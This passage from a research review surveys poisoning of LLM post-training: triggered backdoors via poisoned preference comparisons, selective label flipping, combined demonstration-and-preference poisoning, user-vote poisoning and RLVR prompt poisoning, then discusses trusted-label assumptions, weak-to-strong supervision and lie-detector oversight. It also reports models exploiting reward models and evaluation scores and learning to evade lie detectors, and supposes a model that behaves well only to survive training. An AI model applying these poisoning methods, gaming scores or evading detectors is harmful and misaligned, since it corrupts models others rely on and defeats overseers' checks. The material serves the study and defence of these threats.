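Clean training can still remove a backdoor as a side effect, when a correction on ordinary inputs carries over to inputs with the trigger. This happened when Souly and colleagues taught their models to answer German questions in English, and apparently when Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to refuse harmful requests. In both cases, the clean labels contradicted the behaviour the attacker wanted, on inputs much like those in the poison. Clean training didn't remove backdoors that produced gibberish or leaked prompts, behaviours that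 ordinary demonstrations wouldn't normally address. A developer who can guess what an attacker wants may therefore be able to weaken a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

That advantage may shrink as models improve. Later training removes the backdoor only if the model treats a request with the trigger like the same request without it. A model that distinguishes the two well can learn to refuse the request without the trigger and still comply with the one that has it. This would explain why the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, especially in larger models, though the heavy, deliberate training that planted them may also be responsible. None of these published experiments tested a backdoor that was planted in pretraining and makes the model comply with harmful requests on a model near the current frontier.

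Poison without a trigger is easier to correct, because the unwanted behaviour appears whenever someone asks about the topic. If a developer discovers that a model always recommends one brand of printer, they can address the problem directly with labelled examples about printers. But the developer has to think to check printers first, and post-training data covers a limited number of topics, so an attacker can pick an obscure one.

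An attacker who uses a trigger must choose how rare to make it. A very rare string will almost certainly be missing from the clean labels, but someone then has to put it in the deployed model's input. A common phrase would appear there without the attacker's help, but the developer's own data might contain it with correct labels that contradict the poison. The file paths in Hu and colleagues' study avoid both problems, because they are common on one organisation's computers and may be missing from a general set of demonstrations. If that organisation suspected that someone would use its paths as triggers, it could add them to the training tasks.

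The researchers also gave the attacker no access to post-training in these experiments. But someone who writes demonstrations or compares answers for a developer can put the trigger directly into the labelled data, along with the response they want the model to learn.

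## Poisoning human preferences and automated rewards

A labeller who compares two responses has less direct control over the model than someone who writes demonstrations, because the labeller doesn't write either response. But the labeller's choices influence the reward model, which also scores responses to prompts the labeller never saw.

### From a choice to a score

Let r(p, x) be the score that the reward model gives to response x after prompt p. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a labeller choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training reduces this loss:

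loss = −log σ(r(p, chosen) − r(p, rejected)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model already scores a refusal two points above a harmful answer. When an honest labeller chooses the refusal, the loss is 0.13 and the comparison hardly changes the reward model. A dishonest labeller who chooses the harmful answer raises the loss to 2.13, and that comparison pulls the two scores together about seven times as hard as the honest one pushes them apart.

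The main model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and the developer adjusts it to maximise:

average of r(p, x) − β × (distance from the starting model)

The second term keeps the model from producing nonsense that scores well. The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). No person judges the responses during PPO, so any error in the reward model directly affects training.

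### One annotator and a secret word

In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two responses. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied what a dishonest annotator could do in that position. The annotator writes harmful requests, ends each with a secret trigger word, and always chooses the more harmful response. The goal is a model that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger and refuses it without the trigger.

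The researchers simulated this by adding the trigger to some of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF and swapping their labels. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the data. Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the harmless response higher in 73% of test pairs. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, this fell to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger but was 74.5% on prompts without it. On prompts with the trigger, it fell to 28.2% with 5% poisoned and 27.2% with 10%. A reward model that reversed every choice of the clean one would score about 27%, so these results are close to the attack's maximum effect. A single-character trigger worked about as well as a long one.

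The final model was much harder to corrupt. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the researchers poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model.

Part of the difference comes from PPO, where a harmful response can earn a high score only if the main model writes one, and a model trained to be harmless rarely does. The attacker can't supply or label responses at this stage. More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model favour harmful responses by a wider margin and by putting more prompts with the trigger into PPO. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that the method tolerates some poison because it has to tolerate frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

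A 3% poisoning rate was enough when the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. A 3% rate was also enough with a second round of PPO on the same prompts, though the backdoor was weaker than with a 5% rate and one round.

All these results assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in PPO and doesn't check for hostile labels. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. A dishonest ranker then couldn't insert a trigger, and a dishonest prompt writer couldn't rank the harmful response higher. Screening for harmful prompts would not help, since developers collect such prompts on purpose to teach the model to refuse them.

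### Choosing which labels to flip

An annotator who can't edit prompts can still bias a model by choosing carefully which labels to flip. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which would cost more for customers who pay by the token. They also wanted the model to stay safe, because a developer would notice if it became harmful.

RankPoison chooses which labels to flip in three steps. It first finds comparisons in which the labeller preferred the shorter response. It then keeps those where a clean reward model gives both responses similar safety scores, so that a flip does little damage to safety. Finally, it flips the labels where the difference in length is greatest.

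Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of 330,000 comparisons and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO. Every flip favoured the longer response. They compared this attack with one that flipped labels at random among comparisons where the flip would also favour the longer response.

| Training data | Average answer, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
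|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The second step kept the attack inconspicuous. Without it, 82.4% of answers were longer than the clean model's, but 16.7% were harmful. The step also makes the flipped labels harder to spot, because the two responses are so close in safety that honest labellers could easily disagree about them.

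Wang and colleagues also made the longer answers depend on an ordinary word, "How". They flipped labels only for prompts containing it, and the poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean model to 70.2% of those prompts and 54.4% of others. The trigger was already in the data, so having someone else write the prompts would not have prevented this attack.

RankPoison assumes that the attacker can search the whole dataset, which fits a dishonest supplier better than an annotator who sees only their own tasks. Other work suggests that carefully choosing which labels to flip can greatly reduce the number of flips needed. According to *SAFER* (2025), one selective attack manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of preference labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method that takes a planned set of flips and looks for a smaller set that would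 produce the same reward function. But attackers who can only add comparisons may need to add a large number, according to a theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

### Is training without a reward model easier to poison?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score with a quantity computed from the model being trained:

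r(p, x) = β × log(probability of x under the new model / probability of x under the starting model)

Each comparison makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. A poisoned label therefore directly changes the main model, and the attack no longer depends on the model writing a harmful response during training.

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that whether this makes DPO much easier to poison depends on what the attacker knows. They repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters. An attacker who chose comparisons at random needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as with PPO.

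The researchers then assumed an attacker who can train a clean copy of the model and poison the comparisons that the copy has learned most strongly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned in this way, and 3.43 with 4% poisoned at random. Rando and Tramèr had also tried to choose the best comparisons to poison, but with PPO this did not make their attack much more efficient.

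An attacker who lacks access to the target model would lose much of this advantage. The most useful comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5% with each other. Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison about 25% of the data to make a model harmful on all prompts, even with careful selection, because every honest comparison then counted against the attack.

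*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between DPO and PPO. In a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning a random 2% of the comparisons produced a 100% attack success rate with DPO. With PPO, poisoning even 5% had no meaningful effect if the attacker poisoned only the preference data.

That result seems to contradict Rando and Tramèr, whose attack on PPO succeeded at 5%. But for simplicity, they had also used the poisoned data for the demonstrations before PPO. They say that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments suggest that poisoning the demonstrations may have mattered, although those experiments used different models and a different trigger.

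### Two weak attacks that succeed together

Sanderson and colleagues' main finding concerns poisoning at two stages of post-training. They first trained models on 24,500 demonstrations, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then reduced that rate almost to zero. A developer who tested the finished model would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

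But the backdoor returned when the preference data was poisoned as well. With PPO, poisoning 2% of the refusals and 5% of the comparisons produced a working backdoor, though neither did so alone. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, and at most 1% of the comparisons gave a success rate near 100%. The poisoned demonstrations probably help because they teach the model to write harmful responses after the trigger, which the corrupted reward model can then reward.

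In these experiments a single attacker used the same trigger at both stages. A contractor that supplies both demonstrations and comparisons could do the same, and testing each dataset separately would underestimate the danger.

### Larger models and unfamiliar triggers

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. One attack was meant to make the model mention a particular company or political topic after the trigger. In 3% of the comparisons, they had another model insert the name into the preferred response with as few changes as possible. An inspector would usually still agree that this response was better, so securing the labels would give little protection.

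The attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, it raised the frequency of mentions by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 with 9 billion parameters and by 81.9 for Qwen-1.5 with 14 billion. Model size had no consistent effect. The increase was 8.0 points for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 54.0 for the largest, but among Llama 2 models it was 66.9 points at 7 billion parameters and only 12.0 at 13 billion.

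Their second attack added the trigger and swapped the labels on 5% of the comparisons to make responses worse in one respect, such as helpfulness. Here the pattern was more regular. In all six model families they tested at more than one size, the largest model's scores fell further than the smallest's. For Qwen-2.5, the average drop rose steadily from 16.3 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 33.5 at 32 billion. Larger models may have fallen further because they started with higher scores, but these figures show no sign that size protects a model.

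An unusual trigger worked far better than an ordinary one when the researchers tried to make Llama 3 mention Tesla. The word "SUDO", which honest users rarely type, raised the frequency of mentions by 96.6 points. Asking "What do you think?", as honest users often do at the end of a prompt, raised it by 5.6 points.

The models also responded to triggers that were not in the training data, as Hu and colleagues' agent did with new file paths. Fu and colleagues stated the current year in every prompt and poisoned only the prompts dated 2024 or 2025. Llama 3's helpfulness score was about 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 for 2024. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in training.

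They also compared DPO with four alternatives. The least vulnerable, IPO, reduced the average damage from 30.0 to 22.7 points. A version of DPO designed to handle accidental labeling errors reduced it only to 28.6, which is unsurprising because the errors here were deliberate.

### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on users' upvotes and downvotes of chatbot responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary account. The attacker can't write the model's responses, but can ask it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvote the response when it gives the false one. If the developer trains on that vote, the model becomes more likely to state the falsehood elsewhere.

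In their main tests, the researchers poisoned 200 of 2,000 training examples for a model with 7 billion parameters. To find the most that preference training could do, they first put false answers directly into the data. The model then gave the false answer to 93% of open questions about the topic, while its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. They report that the version using only prompts and votes also planted invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits, and that it worked with both DPO and a method that trains on single votes instead of pairs.

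A real attacker would struggle to supply 10% of the votes for a popular chatbot. Hillel and colleagues argue that a few hundred votes may be enough, citing Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. That finding comes from pretraining and fine-tuning on written examples, and nobody has shown that it holds for votes.

### A correct checker and a poisoned prompt

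Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program that checks the result, so there is no annotator to bribe and no reward model to corrupt. Developers commonly use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times and the program marks every attempt. Training then reinforces each attempt according to how it compares with the others:

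advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to repeat everything it wrote in the passing attempts, including parts the program never checked.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) exploited automated rewards without altering the program that checks answers. Each poisoned prompt combined a real problem, such as a mathematics problem, with a harmful request. Instructions and worked examples led the model either to respond to both or to refuse and stop. A refusal left the problem unsolved and earned no reward. If the model complied with the harmful request and then solved the problem, the program correctly marked the answer as right, and training reinforced the whole response.

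The method relies on safety-trained models occasionally producing harmful responses. Guo and colleagues used several open models to find prompts on which the outcome varied between attempts, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt at a prompt gets the same reward.

They added 200 of these prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, about 2% of the data. Training on the poisoned mathematics set raised the rate of harmful responses to prompts with the trigger from 9.0% to 75.7% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. After training on clean problems only, the rate was 10.7%. Poisoning did not reduce the model's accuracy in mathematics. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were somewhat less vulnerable, with rates of 74.4%, 67.1% and 64.3% at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

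The backdoor also worked on harmful tasks unlike those in the poisoned data, such as misuse of software tools. Its success rate on these tasks was 81.9%, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor planted with the same number of demonstrations. Guo and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model to reproduce particular responses, while reinforcement learning amplifies harmful responses the model produced itself.

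The trigger is a long block of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to detect than a single word. A developer could also search a mathematics dataset for harmful requests, which are expected in preference data but out of place among mathematics problems.

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their study because they consider it robust to poisoned preferences. Guo and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their attack came through the prompts. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines another weakness, which arises when many independent computers share the work of GRPO training. The usual checks cover only the format and the final answer, so a dishonest participant can add other material to a response that passes.

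### How much poison each attack needed

| Study | Year | Model | Share poisoned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B | 0.5% of comparisons | Accuracy with trigger fell from 73% to 42.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr, final model | 2023 | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 5% of comparisons | Harmful responses after the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | LLaMA, 7B | 5% of labels | 73.1% of answers longer than the clean model's |
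| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | 2024 | Llama 2, 7B | 0.5% selected, or 4% random | Similar harmfulness after the trigger |
| Fu and colleagues, DPO | 2024 | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | 3% of comparisons | Mentions of a name up by 0.7 to 81.9 points |
| Hillel and colleagues | 2025 | Zephyr, 7B | 10% of feedback examples | False facts and insecure code |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B | 2% of comparisons | 100% attack success |
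| Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B | 5% of comparisons | No meaningful effect without poisoned demonstrations |
| Guo and colleagues, RLVR | 2026 | Llama 3, 8B | 200 prompts, about 2% | Harmful responses up from 9.0% to 75.7% |

If 20 annotators do equal amounts of work, each supplies 5% of the comparisons, enough for Rando and Tramèr's attack to corrupt both the reward model and the final model. With 200 annotators, each supplies 0.5%, which was enough to corrupt only the reward model. A larger workforce therefore protects the developer if the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the data.

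The evidence is divided on whether the share or the number of poisoned prompts matters more. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share does, because poisoning 3% of the prompts over two rounds of PPO worked less well than poisoning 5% over one. But the second round repeated the same prompts instead of adding new ones, and they never varied the size of the dataset. Guo and colleagues did, and found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. If that holds more widely, adding honest problems to an RLVR dataset gives little protection, however reliable the program that marks the answers is.

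## What alignment analysis assumes about the source of labels

The attacks on human feedback all need a dishonest person who writes prompts, compares responses, votes or supplies data. Much theoretical work on alignment does not consider such a person. It assumes that the overseer, whoever is responsible for judging what an AI system does, can obtain some labels that no adversary controls. These trusted labels may be few, expensive and slow to obtain.

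An early version of the assumption appears in Marcus Hutter's work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter pictured this channel as a device like a webcam or microphone. According to *AI safety mindset*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, he imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. But an agent that only maximises this number could do just as well by taking over the channel, so the adversary who corrupts the labels could be the system learning from them.

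### A few expensive labels

In 2016, Paul Christiano, who later helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made trusted but scarce labels central to several proposals. In what he called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a system must do well on every attempt but receives its true reward on only some of them, because the "ground truth" procedure that produces the reward takes a lot of resources to run.

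In *Handling adversarial errors*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano worked out how scarce feedback weakens limits on a learner's mistakes. For some learning methods, theorists can prove a limit on the total number of mistakes, but a mistake counts towards the limit only if the learner gets feedback on it. Suppose the overseer checks a random 1% of decisions. On average, the learner makes 99 unchecked bad decisions before one receives negative feedback, and all 100 count as a single mistake. A limit of ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If the developer stops giving feedback and releases a fixed version of the system, there is no limit on the number of bad decisions.

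That offers little protection against a backdoor. An agent overseen in this way might run an attacker's command dozens of times before anyone checked one of the decisions to run it, and the attacker in Hu and colleagues' experiment needed the command to run only once.

Christiano also gave an example in which every label is correct and the system still learns the wrong answer. An overseer asks whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. The overseer can't count them, so it asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random and checks that answer in the same way. This continues down to a single number, and a person checks whether that number is prime.

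Suppose a system wrongly treats 1 as prime but is otherwise consistent. Its answers about the whole range and every smaller range that includes 1 are then wrong, but they all agree with each other. The overseer finds the error only when the random search ends at 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. More careful hand checks wouldn't help. Christiano concluded that an overseer needs some way to direct the system's attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

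He recommended designing for the worst possible errors even when nobody is attacking, because a system that can withstand those is also safe from problems its designers haven't thought of. He also gave a reason, which he called outlandish, why errors might come at the worst time. Training keeps models that perform well, and one of them might perform well only because that is how it survives training. It might behave differently once its survival no longer depended on performance.

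### Are control and security the same problem?

Also in 2016, Christiano argued that controlling AI systems and securing them pose basically the same problems. He expected the technical difficulties to appear first in security, and thought that describing them as security problems would make them sound less exotic.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, hoped that this was wrong, or at least that some solution to the control problem would not require a system to withstand adversarial inputs. Christiano replied that he would settle for a system that could withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. A far smarter adversary could always find a way in, if only by breaking the system's physical security. Ordinary security flaws are troubling because an attacker doesn't have to be much smarter than the defender to use them.

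Dai didn't see how this made the task easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove that it is secure, or find its flaws before the adversary does. A proof would need a formal definition of "not smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. A defender also can't expect to find every flaw that a slightly smarter adversary could find. Christiano thought the only viable option was adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that make the system fail and the developer trains the system on them.

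Dai answered that a red team needs a human judge to label which of the system's outputs are catastrophic failures, and there are bound to be some that a human can't recognise. The red team won't learn to look for those, but a capable enough AI will eventually be able to cause them. Christiano responded that he hoped to start with a system that handles most inputs well and make bad inputs steadily harder to find. He acknowledged that this would never repair weaknesses that the learning process itself introduces. Those weaknesses would seem to include a backdoor learned from poisoned text.

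Another participant doubted that control problems would generally show up first as security problems, because an AI system might be able to cause harm in ways that outside attackers could not. The participant gave the example of a system that fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders would struggle to trigger the failure without knowing the password. For an equivalent attack, they would have to feed the system training data that makes it fail when they later show it a password. The participant wrote that this "seems hard to engineer" but might be possible.

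The first backdoor papers appeared the following year, with a sticker or a pair of glasses as the trigger. By 2019 the method also worked on reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine Learning Systems by Manipulating Training Data* (2019) reported on TrojDRL, an attack that planted hidden behaviours in these agents by poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data, though the attacker had access to the training process.

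This example supports Christiano's view, because an ordinary attacker could cause a failure that had seemed specific to AI control.

### Reasons to assume trusted labels

With trusted labels, a researcher can study one problem at a time. If a system misbehaves after training on labels that someone may have corrupted, the cause could be the labels or the way the system generalised from them. In the example of the primes, the hand checks are trusted, so the fault must lie in which numbers the overseer checked.

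Trusted labels may also be few enough to protect. An overseer who checks 1% of a million decisions needs 10,000 labels. Several people could judge each of those decisions independently, and the developer could record who judged what, which would be impractical for trillions of tokens of web text.

The strongest reason to assume some trusted labels is that nobody can define success without a trusted signal. An attacker who might control every label could always make two opposite rules look equally correct, as in Kearns and Li's proof, so no learner could tell which one the developer intended. The developer's judgment of whether the finished system behaves as intended is also a label that someone has to trust.

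None of this makes the assumption true of any particular developer. It explains why researchers who want to study generalisation start there.

### What the assumption can hide

The assumption is least plausible for the labels that alignment researchers worry about most. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an AI system that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. If an honest expert approves such code because it looks fine, the label is worth little, however well the developer protects it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment theory, listed the difficulty of evaluating actions as the first of six problems in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

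A system in training may also learn to produce such mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment schemes implicitly depend on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main system. When the main system trains on a helper's feedback, it earns more reward by finding outputs that the helper wrongly rates highly. The essay therefore treats exploiting the helper as part of the main system's training objective. It adds that the "adversary" may be no more intelligent than the training algorithm.

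These objections imply that labels can be untrustworthy even if no outsider has tampered with them. A system that misleads its overseer influences the label without anyone bribing a labeller or editing a database. Assuming that labels are safe from outsiders is therefore much weaker than assuming that they are correct. Helper systems make outside tampering harder to distinguish from other sources of error, because an attacker who poisons a helper's training data can cause it to produce labels that serve the attacker, without altering the labels afterwards.

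### Integrity, accuracy and coverage

Three separate properties can make labels trustworthy. Suppose a developer pays a doctor to mark a chatbot's medical answers as safe or unsafe. The labels have integrity if nobody bribed her or changed her marks afterwards, and accuracy if she judged the answers correctly. They have coverage if she saw the kinds of answers where the chatbot's behaviour matters. If an honest and excellent doctor never sees a question about a rare drug, her labels have integrity and accuracy but not coverage. In an example from MIRI's talk, all the labelled cats are house cats, so the labels don't determine how the system should classify a wild one.

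Christiano's example of the primes has perfect integrity and accuracy and poor coverage. Other lines of research drop different properties.

Burns and colleagues studied accuracy. To imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, they used a small language model to supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. They measured the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

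PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. A strong model that copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the preference data for ChatGPT's reward model. On the language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. These gains are notable because the supervisor's errors depended on the example rather than being random. No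 method worked in every setting, and results were particularly poor for reward modelling, which matters because it is the task closest to how developers actually align models.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman system. Such a system will probably represent human behaviour well, so it could learn to copy people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 could learn to copy a small model's. Their large models had also trained on text by people who could do the tasks well, so they had already been exposed to good performance.

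Burns and colleagues explain the strong model's success by saying that its supervisor doesn't have to teach it anything new, only to draw out what it already knows. If so, protection against bad labels depends on the pretraining data. A model that relies on what it learned from web text will sometimes correct its supervisor's mistakes, but if that text was poisoned, it could also override a good label in the attacker's favour. Their experiments had no attacker, so they didn't test this.

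They also kept correct labels to measure their results, and admit that nobody will have these for tasks that people can't evaluate. They repeatedly checked performance against the correct labels while developing their methods, but held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks until the end.

More recent work gets much higher scores but still needs correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a pair of small Qwen models. Claude agents then reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, costing about $18,000. The agents could measure their progress because they had access to an evaluation server. Anthropic reports that they also found unanticipated ways to exploit the score. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement vanished in production.

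*Trust Functions* (2026) has a second model predict which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct, using the supervisor's internal activity, and trains the strong model only on those labels. On general knowledge, mathematics and chess puzzles, the strong model did nearly as well as one trained on correct labels. The second model presumably has to learn from some cases with known answers, so the method reduces the need for accurate labels but doesn't remove it. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that the weak supervisor's quality limits how well the strong model performs, and that a strong model trained too long on weak labels will start to fit their errors.

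### Labels that can't tell honesty from imitation

Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano and others set out in 2022, drops the assumptions about both label accuracy and coverage. Burns and colleagues describe the goal as getting a superhuman model to reveal what it knows, even under worst-case assumptions. Honesty, meaning that a model reports what it believes, is a special case of this problem.

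Trusted labels can fail to distinguish between two very different models. An honest model outputs its own best estimate of the correct answer, while the other outputs its prediction of the labeller's answer. Their answers differ only where the labeller would be wrong. If the training data contains no such cases, both models have the same loss, so training does not favour the honest one. If it does contain them, the labels include the labeller's mistakes, and training favours the model that imitates those mistakes.

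Clean labels fail to reveal a backdoor for a similar reason, but a correct label on an example containing the trigger would distinguish the two models. With latent knowledge, the overseer may be unable to produce the label that would distinguish them.

Burns and colleagues also describe a milder problem, easy-to-hard generalisation, in which the supervisor labels easy examples reliably and leaves hard ones unlabelled. Success depends on the model applying what it learns from the easy examples to the hard ones.

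### A lie detector in place of a trusted labeller

If trusted labels are expensive, a developer can save them for the responses most likely to be deceptive. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) introduced a method that does this, called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested SOLiD on larger models and examined whether a developer could do without the trusted labeller.

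The method begins with a set of responses that someone has correctly labelled as truthful or deceptive. The researchers record the model's internal activity at its middle layer as it reads each response, and fit a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They then run this lie detector on the responses in the preference data. Those it flags go to an expensive labeller who reliably prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one who can fall for a plausible lie.

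Hollinsworth and colleagues simulated both labellers. They scored a lie that passed the detector 2, a truthful response 1 and a flagged lie −1. They chose the preferred response at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so a lie that passed was preferred to a truthful response about 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it in reinforcement learning.

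In the cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, nobody reviews flagged responses. They all receive a score of −1, including truthful ones that the detector flagged by mistake. The formula gives these chances that the truthful response wins:

| Lie | Truthful response | SOLiD | SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | 88% | 88% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 88% | 50% |
| Passed | Passed | 27% | 27% |
| Passed | Flagged | 27% | 5% |

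The experiments used DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, some of them sensitive, and a user's question with one truthful and one deceptive answer. The researchers trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They set the detector to catch between 60% and 99% of the lies in the preference data. After training, GPT-4o judged which of the model's responses were deceptive. A lie counted as undetected if the detector missed it, this time using the same threshold for every run.

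Every question in the test gave the model an opportunity to deceive. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell with model size, from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model, but was still 14% for the largest. The decline was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and some settings had only one run of the largest model.

Removing the trusted labeller made little difference. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% with or without the labeller. The detector rarely flagged truthful responses from the dataset it had trained on, so the labels were nearly the same in both cases.

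The detector wrongly flagged more truthful responses when its training data came from a different source. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. In another test, the detector was trained on text by leading commercial models, but the preference data came from the model in training. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the detector flagged more than half of the truthful responses at its most sensitive settings.

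Hollinsworth and colleagues expect so many false alarms to make SOLiD too expensive, because each one goes to the trusted labeller. Surprisingly, SOLiD-Defer did no worse than the standard version in one test with about 50% false alarms. Judging from the table, this may be because the truthful response still wins about 69% of comparisons if the detector's errors on the two responses are independent, so honest choices outnumber the others. Even so, Hollinsworth and colleagues advise using SOLiD-Defer only when false alarms are rare.

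The study therefore removes trusted labellers from one stage of training but keeps them in another, because the detector has to learn from responses whose truthfulness is already known. Those labels need good coverage, since the detector makes errors on unfamiliar data. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it trained detectors on half the types of lie in a dataset and tested them on the other half. Guessing would rank a lie above a truthful statement 50% of the time, while a detector did so about 95% of the time on familiar types and 70% to 75% on unfamiliar ones.

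The lies in DolusChat were also easier to catch than many others would be. The background facts always contained the truth, so anyone who read them could spot the lie, and every comparison paired a truthful response with a deceptive one. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that when researchers told models to lie, four types of detector worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When researchers trained 13 models to lie, the detectors that read a model's internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. None of these models had been trained specifically to evade a detector.

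The main danger of using a lie detector in training is that the model may learn to evade it. The 2025 study of SOLiD found that models became honest if the detector caught enough lies and training kept the model close to an honest starting point, but that a weaker detector could teach them to lie undetected. Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only to assign labels and never rewarded the model directly for passing it. This reduces the pressure to evade the detector but doesn't remove it, because the reward model learns from labels that favour undetected lies.

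All these studies allow for labels that are wrong or missing, but assume that nobody has tampered with them. The cheap labeller in SOLiD is easily fooled but isn't working for an attacker, and the weak models in Burns and colleagues' experiments make mistakes that no attacker planted. In SOLiD-Defer, the only labels still trusted are those used to train the detector, so they would be an obvious target. One of the datasets that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to train a detector has 612 statements. Somebody could check all of them in a day or two, but an attacker who altered a few dozen might influence every preference label that follows. The researchers didn't test how many alterations it would take.

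## Who produces labels in practice, and how that source can fail

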